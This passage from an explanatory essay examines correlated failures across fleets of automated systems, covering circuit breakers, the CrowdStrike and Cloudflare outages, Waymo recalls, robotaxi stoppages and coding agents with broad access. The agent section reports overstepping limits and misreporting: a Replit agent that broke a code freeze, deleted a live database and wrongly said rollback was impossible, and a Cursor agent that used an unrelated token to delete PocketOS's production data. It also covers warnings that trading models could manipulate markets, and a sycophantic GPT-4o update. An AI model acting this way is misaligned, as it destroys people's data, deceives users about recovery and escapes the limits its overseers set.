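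The staff also concluded that the first limit was too low. The Dow had risen so much that 350 points was only a 4.54% fall, and a fall of that size had happened on 11 earlier days since 1945. Exchanges therefore switched to percentages in 1998. A company that caps an agent at a fixed number of payments an hour could have the same problem as its business grows.

On 4 January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a main share index fell 5% and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market reached both limits that day and again on 7 January, when it closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators then suspended the rule. The limits were so close together that traders who had just seen the first halt had good reason to fear the second.

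The US halts did better in March 2020, when the S&P 500 fell 7% on four days as the pandemic spread. It did not reach the 13% limit on any of those days. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had worked as intended and found no significant magnet effect. We can't know what would have happened without the halts, and the government was also intervening to support the economy, but wide gaps between limits seem to be the better design.

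The right length for a trading pause depends on its purpose. Five seconds was long enough for computers to place new orders in 2010, but not for a person to read a news story and reconsider. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee praised the CME's pause but thought five seconds might be too short if major news broke. A 15-minute halt gives people time to decide, but sellers who need cash cannot get it until trading resumes.

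### AI agents as traders

An AI agent could choose its own trading strategy, whereas older trading programs follow strategies that people have specified or tested in detail. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that firms using similar models might take similar positions and sell together in a crisis. It also said that a model could learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it, without its managers intending this. In February 2025, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, described a similar hypothetical scenario in which profit-seeking agents converge on manipulating the market.

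Language models usually take seconds to answer, so they are poorly suited to trades that must happen in thousandths of a second. They are more likely to decide what to trade and leave the orders to faster programs. Having agents make these decisions could worsen the magnet effect. The trading models of 1997 ignored halts, but an agent that has read the exchange's rules can work out that it should sell before one, and many copies of the same agent could reach that conclusion from the same news.

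Exchanges can cancel absurd trades, and because every trade passes through them, they can halt all trading at once. Agents outside financial markets usually lack both protections. Limits on the running total or the rate of actions would not have stopped the coding agent that deleted a company's database in nine seconds, because a single action did the harm. Such an action needs a holding period before it takes effect.

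## One defect in every vehicle and computer, from 2024

Knight Capital's faulty program ran on only one of eight servers. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its customers' computers around the world, and by Microsoft's estimate 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. The machines belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and other organisations that had little in common except that CrowdStrike supplied their security software.

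### Two files that went everywhere

CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches a computer for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can halt the whole computer and not just one program. CrowdStrike released new versions of Falcon in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. But it sent small files describing newly discovered methods of attack to every customer at once, so that they would arrive quickly.

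CrowdStrike explained the crash in *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). The new file contained a rule with 21 fields, but Falcon supplied values for only 20. Earlier files had accepted any value in the last field, so Falcon had never read one. The new file required a particular value, so Falcon tried to read a 21st value from beyond the end of its list, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had passed the file because it was designed to expect 21 values from Falcon.

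CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which spared computers that had not yet received it. The others restarted, loaded the same file and crashed again, usually before they could download the corrected version, whereas human staff who receive a mistaken instruction can still read the correction. On most of the affected computers, a technician had to start the machine in a restricted mode and delete the file by hand, and many had encrypted disks that needed a recovery key first. If each repair took half an hour, repairing 8.5 million computers would take more than 4 million hours.

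Cloudflare, which carries traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites, had a similar failure on 18 November 2025. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, chief executive Matthew Prince traced it to a change in database permissions. The change made a query return duplicate rows, which went into a file that Cloudflare uses to tell human visitors from bots. Its systems rebuilt this file every five minutes and copied it across the network. The program that read the file could hold only 200 entries and crashed when there were more.

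At first only part of the database had the new permissions, so good and bad files alternated, and websites kept failing and recovering. Engineers suspected an attack. After about three hours they restored most traffic by stopping the copying and sending out an older file, which the machines could still receive. In December, after a second outage, Cloudflare promised to release settings in stages, as it already did with software.

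Both companies had treated data files as safer than programs, although either can change what every machine does. Changing the written instructions, permissions or model that AI agents share can likewise change what all of them do. A company might test a new model for weeks and then edit the instructions of all ten payment agents in one afternoon.

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, is an unusually well-documented case of software doing a job that would otherwise take thousands of people. Vehicle makers in the United States must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and estimate what share of the recalled vehicles have the defect. If a factory fitted some cars with bolts from a bad batch, the share might be 2%. Waymo typically estimates 100% for its software, meaning every recalled car has the fault, though most may never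 meet the conditions that trigger it.

The number of cars that share a fault has grown with the fleet, from 1,212 in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) to 4,488 eighteen months later.

| Report filed | Defect | Vehicles | Response across the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Hitting gates, chains and similar barriers | 1,212 | New software |
| December 2025 | Driving on past stopped school buses | 3,067 | New software, installed over 12 days |
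| May 2026 | Slowing but not stopping for flooded lanes on faster roads | 3,791 | Restrictions the same day |
| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Freeway restrictions, then new software |
| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No driverless freeway trips |

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo restricted all 3,791 affected cars the same day by changing their maps and adding weather controls to keep them away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding.

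No employer could do this with 3,791 human drivers. A taxi firm could message them all, but some would miss the message and others would trust their own judgement of how deep the water was. When a driver gets stuck in a flood and learns from it, the other drivers learn only what they hear about it.

Waymo responded quickly, but these restrictions rely on predicting where roads will flood, and the recall report contains no figures on how well they worked. In May NHTSA reminded Waymo that it still had to describe a final remedy.

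The construction-zone defect proved harder to remove. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six occasions in April when Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures. Then on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into active construction lanes. The software had failed to recognise the zones, given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both.

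Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. Between 16 and 29 June it installed software that recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car inside them. Freeway trips began to resume on 25 June.

In the autumn, Waymo cars entered closed lanes again. The new recall documents list eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, Rivers reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). On 5 November, three cars drove into part of US Route 101 that was closed for construction, according to the Associated Press in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, a car tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Video shows an officer swerving in front of it to slow it down, Potter writes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series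 Of Incidents*.

Waymo changed its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (quoted in Wilkins, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, 2026). Three days later, three more cars entered lanes marked as closed with cones.

On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard". The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. On 19 November it filed the recall of 4,488 cars. It was still working on a remedy and said the closed-lane incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

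Human drivers also enter construction zones by mistake, so that hazard to road workers is not new. Waymo cars add a hazard because a layout of cones that leads one of them to drive in is likely to lead the next to do the same. A road crew that has just dodged a distracted driver can reasonably expect the next driver to stay out, but it has less reason to expect this of a second Waymo after the first has driven in.

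### Crashes that robotaxis avoid

Recall reports omit the hazards that automation removes. People drive drunk, look at their phones and fall asleep at the wheel, and Waymo's software does none of these things. In a peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers. They matched the human figures to the locations, road types and vehicle types in Waymo's service. Waymo's rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96% lower (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Its rates of injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also lower, and its rate was not significantly higher for any of the 11 crash types.

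The researchers worked for Waymo, although they took its crash data from reports that companies must file with NHTSA. People often fail to report minor crashes, so the human injury rate includes an estimate of unreported ones. The data end in January 2025, ten months before Waymo offered freeway rides to the public, so they don't show how safe its cars are on the roads where cars entered closed lanes. They also cover too few miles to show whether Waymo prevents deaths. At the American rate of roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have about 0.7 deaths in 56.7 million miles.

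Waymo's newer figures, which Potter quotes, show 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries. But a crash rate doesn't count a car that drives through a construction zone and hits nobody. It is also an average, and the variance formula for correlated errors shows that a good average can still allow a rare day when a great many cars fail together.

Even with these limits, the evidence of fewer injuries on city streets is strong. If Waymo had taken its cars off every road in November, many passengers would have travelled with human drivers instead, and some would probably have been hurt. Banning the cars only from freeways keeps most of the safety benefit.

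### Releasing in stages and going back

In a staged release, a company sends a change to a few units first and to the rest only if those work properly. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1% of the affected machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The fault appeared within minutes, so even a short first stage would have been enough to catch it. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing these files in stages.

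Releasing software in stages is much less effective at catching rare faults. Eight closed-lane incidents in 37 days among 4,488 cars is about one per 21,000 car-days of service, assuming every car was in service every day. At that rate, a trial on 1% of the fleet, or 45 cars, would take about 460 days on average to produce one incident. If incidents happen independently, a two-week trial has a 97% chance of producing none, in which case the faulty software would go out to the whole fleet. Engineers can also test new software in simulations and on recordings of past incidents, but these tests mostly cover situations the engineers already know about.

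A trial can also miss a fault because the conditions that trigger it never arise, as happened with Knight Capital's staged installation. A company that tests driving software in July will encounter few school buses. Waymo's school-bus fault came with a release dated 20 August 2025, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September, and the first known incident occurred on 22 September.

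The fault arose from a combination of old and new software. Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

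Sometimes a trial measures the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the small number of users who had tried the update before its release seemed to like it, though some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

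Automatic rollback returns a unit to its previous version when a measurement passes a limit. The part that performs the rollback has to survive the fault. Many Android phones, for example, keep two copies of the operating system. An update changes the copy that is not in use, and if the phone can't start from that copy, it goes back to the other. A similar system could have let the crashed Windows machines restart with CrowdStrike's previous file.

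A rollback also works only if the previous version is safe, and at Knight Capital it was not. A rollback also can't undo what a unit has already done. A company can restore its payment agents to last week's version in a minute, but it still has to ask its suppliers to return any mistaken payments.

A company can also keep an older version on part of its fleet, so that a fault in the latest version affects only the rest. This works only if the versions do not share the fault. Computers that CrowdStrike's customers had kept a version behind still crashed if that version read the same file. Waymo's flood recall covered the fifth and sixth generations of its driving system. Old versions also have security holes and other faults that the new one fixes, so the practice protects mainly against mistakes in recent changes.

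A company can limit where and when a system operates without understanding the fault. Engineers call the permitted conditions the operational design domain. If a car's route planner cannot use freeways, it will not choose a route through a closed freeway lane, however badly the car recognises cones. Waymo's software change on 6 November only made its cars less likely to enter a closed lane. In the order of safety measures that ISO sets for machine designers, taking cars off freeways eliminates the hazard, while better cone recognition reduces the risk.

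A limit also needs a way to end. Waymo plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, according to Paoletto in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). This lets it gather evidence while passengers stay on other roads, though the specialist has the monitoring task that Bainbridge thought people did badly.

### Slow releases and urgent repairs

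A repair is also an update, and it can contain a new fault. But the longer a company takes to release it in stages, the longer some units run with the old fault.

Waymo's engineers identified the school-bus fault in October 2025. On 30 October the company decided to send out a repair ahead of its normal schedule, and it installed the repair in stages from 5 to 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations that its cars received for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November. At least one came during the rollout, presumably to a car that did not yet have the repair.

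Suppose N cars each cause harm at a rate of h per day, and a company installs the repair evenly over T days. On average, half of the cars are unrepaired during that time:

cost of releasing slowly = h × N × T ÷ 2

Waymo's fleet received 12 citations in 51 days, or about 0.24 a day, which is h × N. Over a 12-day release, the cost is 0.24 × 12 ÷ 2, or about 1.4 citations. Releasing the repair to every car at once avoids this cost but risks another:

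cost of releasing at once = q × L

Here q is the probability that the repair contains a serious fault that a staged release would have caught, and L is the extra loss if that fault reaches every car. If L were equivalent to 1,000 citations, the staged release would be better whenever q was above 0.14%.

By this calculation, Waymo was probably right to go slowly, but the result depends on how harm is measured. Police and cameras miss many violations, and no number of citations is equivalent to an injured child. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally, and Waymo's Safety Board considered how often they do so before it decided on a recall.

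The repair may have been inadequate. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the school-bus incidents happened after Waymo reported the repair complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

Cloudflare's second outage, on 5 December 2025, came from hurrying to protect customers against a newly published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. Its engineers sent one of their changes through a system that updates the whole network within seconds. According to the company's *Cloudflare outage on December 5, 2025*, the change triggered an old programming error, and requests making up about 28% of its web traffic failed for 25 minutes. A slower release would have limited the damage but might have left some customers open to attack for longer.

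Often the best response is to restrict what the agents may do immediately and take longer over the repair. Withdrawing a permission is usually simpler than rewriting software, and a company can test the command that does it in advance. Waymo took this approach with floods and freeways. Its report on the school-bus fault lists no such restriction, perhaps because avoiding every street with a school bus would have stopped much of its service twice a day. In a payments office, the company could hold every invoice in the redesigned layout, keep paying the others and take a week to test the repair.

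The restriction has to leave the system in a safe state. For a car, stopping is not always safe, as when robotaxis stopped in traffic in San Francisco and Wuhan.

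## Whole fleets that stop or call for help at once, from 2025

Machines are usually safest when stopped because they have little energy left to hurt anyone. A stopped factory press is in nobody's way, but a car that stops on a public road blocks a lane. Other drivers have to brake or steer around it, and its passengers may have to get out in traffic. One stopped car is usually a nuisance until a tow truck arrives, but a hundred that stop within minutes of each other can block the roads that tow trucks and ambulances need.

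Engineers of automated vehicles call the safe state a minimal risk condition. Bryant Walker Smith, a scholar of automated-driving law, wants the industry's main standard to define the term. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he writes that a car arguably hasn't reached this condition if it pauses in a moving lane to wait for help where a human driver would not. He would classify such a car as still needing a human driver in reserve.

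### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop. Sometimes the software also sends a request to a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go, and the car waits for the reply. Waymo introduced these checks when its fleet was small, and they worked in smaller outages, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

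Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that the cars' requests for help rose far above normal at about 5 p.m. and replies slowed. Some cars sat at dark signals until somebody answered.

The city's account is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Combined with Waymo's, it gives this sequence:

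| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Emergency dispatchers start calling Waymo's hotline |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation surge |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers ask Waymo to move a car blocking a fire crew, and are still on hold ten minutes later |
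| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of Waymo cars causing trouble |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time driving in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, which some outlets misreported as more than 1,500 stalled cars. After over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

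SFMTA found reports of 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Waymo cars blocked public transport in seven of them, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Staff were too busy to record every incident, so the real number was probably higher.

Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The people on the hotline were the backup for getting a stopped car out of the way, but the same event stopped the cars and overloaded the hotline, which makes this a common-cause failure.

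Waymo reported no notable difficulty in the first hours, but Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, told a hearing that problems started "almost immediately", according to The Voice of San Francisco. The car at the substation was in the way well before requests surged, so the backlog may not explain that incident.

Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, told the same hearing that the company had kept service running at first because it wanted riders to reach their destinations and, based on the utility's estimates, expected power to return sooner. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars had trouble. He called the event an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Suspending service did not quickly resolve the problem,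 presumably because the cars still had to get through dark intersections to park or return to a depot.

### How a backlog stops a fleet

A check that takes one minute can immobilise most of a fleet when requests queue up, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 900 cars are in a blackout. After every 3 minutes of driving, each car sends a request and waits for an operator to clear it. There are 30 operators, and each clears one request a minute.

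The operators clear 30 requests a minute, so 30 cars a minute start moving again. Each drives for 3 minutes before its next request, so about 30 × 3 = 90 cars are moving at any time. The other 810 are waiting, and because the operators clear 30 a minute, each car waits 810 ÷ 30 = 27 minutes.

On an ordinary day, if each car sent one request per hour of driving, 900 cars would send about 15 requests a minute, half of what the same operators can handle.

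Changing one or two of the numbers gives a rough idea of which remedies would help:

| Situation | Cars moving | Cars waiting | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 cars, 30 operators | 90 | 810 | 27 minutes |
| Twice as many operators | 180 | 720 | 12 minutes |
| Twice as many operators and cars | 180 | 1,620 | 27 minutes |
| Requests every 15 minutes of driving | 450 | 450 | 15 minutes |
| 600 cars taken off the road | 90 | 210 | 7 minutes |

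Even with twice as many operators, four out of five cars would be stopped. The company would need at least 225 operators to handle every request without a queue, because each car would spend a quarter of its time being helped. If a company doubles both its fleet and its operators, the wait stays the same but twice as many cars block the streets.

A company may reasonably reduce the number of remote operators per car as its fleet grows, because a large group of operators needs proportionally less spare capacity than a small one when requests come at unrelated times. That no longer holds in a blackout, when many requests come at once. KQED reports that in March 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistants for about 3,000 cars across the country, or about one for every 43 cars.

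The real backlog was much milder than the invented one. Waymo's cars averaged about two long stops each over 11 hours. Reply times are unknown. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026) complained to the commission that Waymo had not disclosed them or the number of requests.

The example is too optimistic because it has each car leave as soon as an operator clears it. On a real street, the car in front may still be waiting. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in images of the blackout and suggested that operators might have to free particular cars first. Operators who take requests strictly in order of arrival may spend time on cars that still cannot move.

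This queue forms because automation moves the hard decisions of many drivers to a few people. In a taxi company with 900 human drivers, each driver decides whether to cross a dark intersection. Some decide badly, but none has to wait for head office.

The same can happen in an office where payment agents refer unclear invoices to a human reviewer. If a large supplier's new layout leads the agents to refer 200 invoices within an hour, and each takes five minutes to check, the reviewer has almost 17 hours of work. This delay is less serious than one that keeps a patient waiting for an ambulance, because most suppliers can wait two days for their money.

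### Human drivers in the same blackout

Waymo attributed the gridlock mainly to the dark traffic lights, and it was probably right. Police had to direct traffic by hand, and the city advised residents to stay at home. Emergency dispatchers received 3,978 calls, compared with a daily average of 2,785. SFMTA accepts that the large majority of these calls had nothing to do with driverless cars, and that the effects of the stalled cars are hard to separate from those of the outage.

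Cars with human drivers making the same trips would have been stuck in the same jams, and some would have blocked a junction. But a driver who hears a siren can usually edge aside, and a police officer can tell one who doesn't to move. The ambulance crew's colleagues had to telephone a company to get a lane cleared, and 27 minutes after the first call they were still asking when help would arrive.

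The reply is a good answer to the claim that Waymo caused the gridlock but a weak answer to the complaint about blocked emergency vehicles. It also does little to show what would happen with a larger fleet or in a worse emergency, which the city says is its main concern. An earthquake, for example, could damage roads, power lines and mobile networks at once.

### The Wuhan stoppage

The Chinese technology company Baidu runs a robotaxi service, Apollo Go, with more than 1,000 cars in Wuhan. At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police there began receiving reports that its cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer put the number of cars at 100 or more, Reuters reported. Some had stopped in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing, according to TechNode's *Apollo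 Go robotaxi glitch in China’s Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026).

Other vehicles rear-ended some of the stopped robotaxis, but police reported no injuries. Passengers could open the doors, though some hesitated to step out, which was sensible on an expressway. Some passengers were trapped for up to two hours, according to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026).

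FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes a passenger whose screen displayed a message to keep his seat belt on because staff would arrive in about five minutes. After ten minutes he pressed the emergency button and reached an agent, who blamed a network fault and suggested he get out. Tech Brew reports that some emergency buttons apparently did not work, and that a student needed half an hour to reach customer service and never got help.

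Based on preliminary evidence, police said the cause was a "system failure". 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news article published a hundred days later, attributes the stoppage to a loss of contact with Baidu's central computers, which triggered a programmed response that stopped the cars where they were. This explanation fits what the agent told the passenger, but it is not official. FintecDaily noted in September that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or its repairs.

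If the explanation is correct, a safeguard stopped the Wuhan cars, although their cameras, brakes and steering may all have been working. Stopping might be a tolerable precaution for one car with a broken radio link, but the designers would also have had to consider a failure at the other end, which every car depends on. The Wuhan cars may have been unable to reach an operator at all, whereas those in San Francisco could reach one after waiting their turn.

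Baidu suspended its Wuhan service the next day. In April the government stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars nationwide and told cities to review their programmes, according to unnamed sources in a Bloomberg report carried by The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). The freeze prevented companies from enlarging their fleets, starting new trials or entering more cities. The review ended in late June and permits gradually resumed, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). By August Apollo Go was taking passengers again in outlying parts of Wuhan.

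The freeze also held back Baidu's competitors, whose cars had not stopped. It was a defensible precaution while regulators did not know whether other fleets had the same weakness. Keeping the cause secret afterwards is harder to defend. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare published detailed accounts of their failures, which any engineer could use to check other systems.

### A safe state that clears the road

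The most direct remedy is for a car to leave traffic before it stops. In February 2026 China published draft rules for cars whose drivers must be ready to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car must be able to move out of the way of traffic and stop, according to Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026). China's first mandatory safety standard for automated driving, which also covers robotaxis, takes effect on 1 July 2027. It defines when and how a car must carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre, according to Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026).

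A faulty car that heads for the roadside keeps moving for another minute or two. That is probably safer than stopping in a fast lane if the car has only lost its network connection, but a car that has lost its cameras should stop at once. Machine designers face a similar choice between cutting the power immediately and bringing a machine to rest under control. Cars also need somewhere to stop, but many elevated roads have no shoulder, and a hundred cars looking for parking can themselves cause a jam.

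To reach the roadside without a network, a car needs a local fallback that relies only on its own equipment. According to 凤凰网, the June draft of the Chinese standard required this when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. A car with a good fallback also sends fewer requests for help. Waymo marks areas that have a blackout so that its cars need less confirmation there, but somebody has to notice the blackout and the message has to reach the cars, which an earthquake might prevent.

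With fewer confirmations, people also check fewer of the car's decisions. The taxi drivers' alliance, whose members compete with Waymo, quoted an onlooker who said its cars ran through dark intersections during the blackout. This is weak evidence, but a collision at a dark intersection is worse than a blocked lane, and Waymo had added the confirmations to avoid such collisions.

### More operators, fewer cars

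Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Her proposal appears in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. A company would need enough remote staff for the day when most of its cars need help at once, and most of the extra staff would have little to do on other days.

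Shanghai already comes close to this for its trial vehicles. Rules in force since October 2026 require one remote safety officer per car, or one for every three with special approval, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). With one officer for every three cars, the 900 cars in the queue example would have 300 operators, more than the 225 they need. Waymo's 3,000 cars would require 1,000 people on duty, though Waymo's assistants answer questions rather than supervise cars. A company that hired on this scale would give up much of what it saves on drivers.

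On-call staff would cost less. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the San Francisco hearing that the company can add assistants when demand rises. Waymo declined to say when it would have more capacity, according to the county's transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026). Competing companies could share a reserve of staff, but in a blackout they would probably all need it in the same hour.

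Withdrawing cars early costs even less, and in the example it shortens the wait more than doubling the number of operators does. Waymo now has an automatic alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals. The company could respond to an alert by refusing new trips while cars finish their current ones, which would address Cooper's concern about stranding riders. However, people would lose a way to travel during an emergency, sometimes because of a false alarm.

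Staggered stopping applies the same idea to cars that have to halt. Those on bridges and ambulance routes could leave first, while the others keep driving a little longer so that they do not all pull over at once. Waymo sent its cars back to depots in waves. No one can send the cars a schedule while the network is down, so they need to have it stored in advance. Staggering is a poor choice for a fault that makes driving dangerous, because the last cars to stop drive with the fault the longest.

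Some cars will still get stuck, and people have to be able to move them. Shanghai requires operators to dispatch staff to a stuck car within 15 minutes. A California law gave companies until July 2026 to start connecting emergency crews to a human within 30 seconds. Police and firefighters in San Francisco have often moved stalled robotaxis by getting in and driving them. *Opening Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) warns that they could not do this with newer models that have no steering wheel or pedals, and would need a tow truck for each one.

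### Permits that depend on fleet size

Koopman and Cummings both argue that a company should need additional permission once its fleet passes a certain size, and should first have to show that it can handle a large failure. A small trial cannot provide this evidence, because ten cars waiting for help at ten intersections look like ten minor incidents, and a handful of operators can clear them in a minute.

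SFMTA similarly asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and to test those plans in exercises, on the road where necessary. The taxi drivers' alliance wants a cap on the number of robotaxis for the foreseeable future. Waymo told the commission that the blackout had raised no safety or reliability issues that the new rules should address.

If robotaxis injure fewer people than human drivers do, as the evidence from city streets suggests, a cap on fleet size would lead to more injuries by slowing growth, however well a company prepares. A better condition for a permit seems to be a drill in which the company has to clear a few hundred cars from a district within a set time, with the network switched off and the hotline busy. Regulators would also have to count cars across companies, because five fleets of 500 that depend on the same mobile network can stop together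 just as one fleet of 2,500 can.

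## Agents given a worker's access to company systems, from 2025

The damage a coding agent can do depends on the passwords and access tokens it can use, whereas a robotaxi can do harm only where it drives. Coding agents can often use the same passwords and tokens as their human colleagues. In July 2025 and April 2026, two coding agents erased live company databases, although nobody had attacked the agents or asked them to delete anything.

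### A deletion during a code freeze

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, an online community for founders of software companies. In July 2025 he was building an app for it with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. On 18 July he announced that the agent had deleted the app's database. According to SaaStr, the database held records of 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

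Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. But the freeze was only an instruction, and Replit had no way to enforce it. Lemkin also hadn't realised that the development version of the app shared a database with the live one. According to SaaStr, the agent ran destructive commands after its database queries came back empty. If the two versions had used separate databases, the same commands would have destroyed test data instead of live data.

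When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried one anyway and it worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The Stack (2025) found that Replit's introductory guide already explained that a rollback reverses database changes. SaaStr notes that the agent could not read Replit's internal documentation on backups, so its answer may have been a bad guess rather than an attempt to hide anything. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge such a statement.

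Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The company separated development databases from live ones, improved its rollbacks and began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. None of these changes enforces a code freeze. Lemkin complained on 20 July that no service like Replit could enforce one, and the agent broke the freeze again seconds later.

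### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described what followed in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

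The agent encountered a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It needed an access token, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to delete the volume with a single request to Railway's API. The volume contained the live database, and within nine seconds the database and its backups were gone.

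On Saturday morning, staff at rental offices had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. PocketOS restored a backup that was three months old. Crane spent the day helping his clients reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

He wrote his post before the data was restored. Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, and on 27 April Crane announced that the company had recovered everything, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

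Railway and PocketOS give different accounts of the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token could do anything its owner could. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied that PocketOS could have limited the token to one workspace, project or environment, but conceded that the broadest kind was the easiest to create. Those limits restrict where a token works more than what it can do there. If the domains belonged to the live project, even a token limited to that project might have been able to delete its database.

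Railway also gave anyone who deleted a volume in its dashboard 48 hours to undo it, but it immediately carried out deletions that programs sent through its API. Railway has since given API deletions the same 48-hour delay.

### The engineer at GitLab

People with this kind of access delete databases too. On 31 January 2017, GitLab, a company that stores programmers' projects, was having trouble copying data from its main database server to a second one. An engineer working late suspected that an empty directory on the second server was blocking the copy and tried to delete it. A second or two later, he noticed that he had run the command on the main server, according to GitLab's timeline, quoted in InfoQ (2017).

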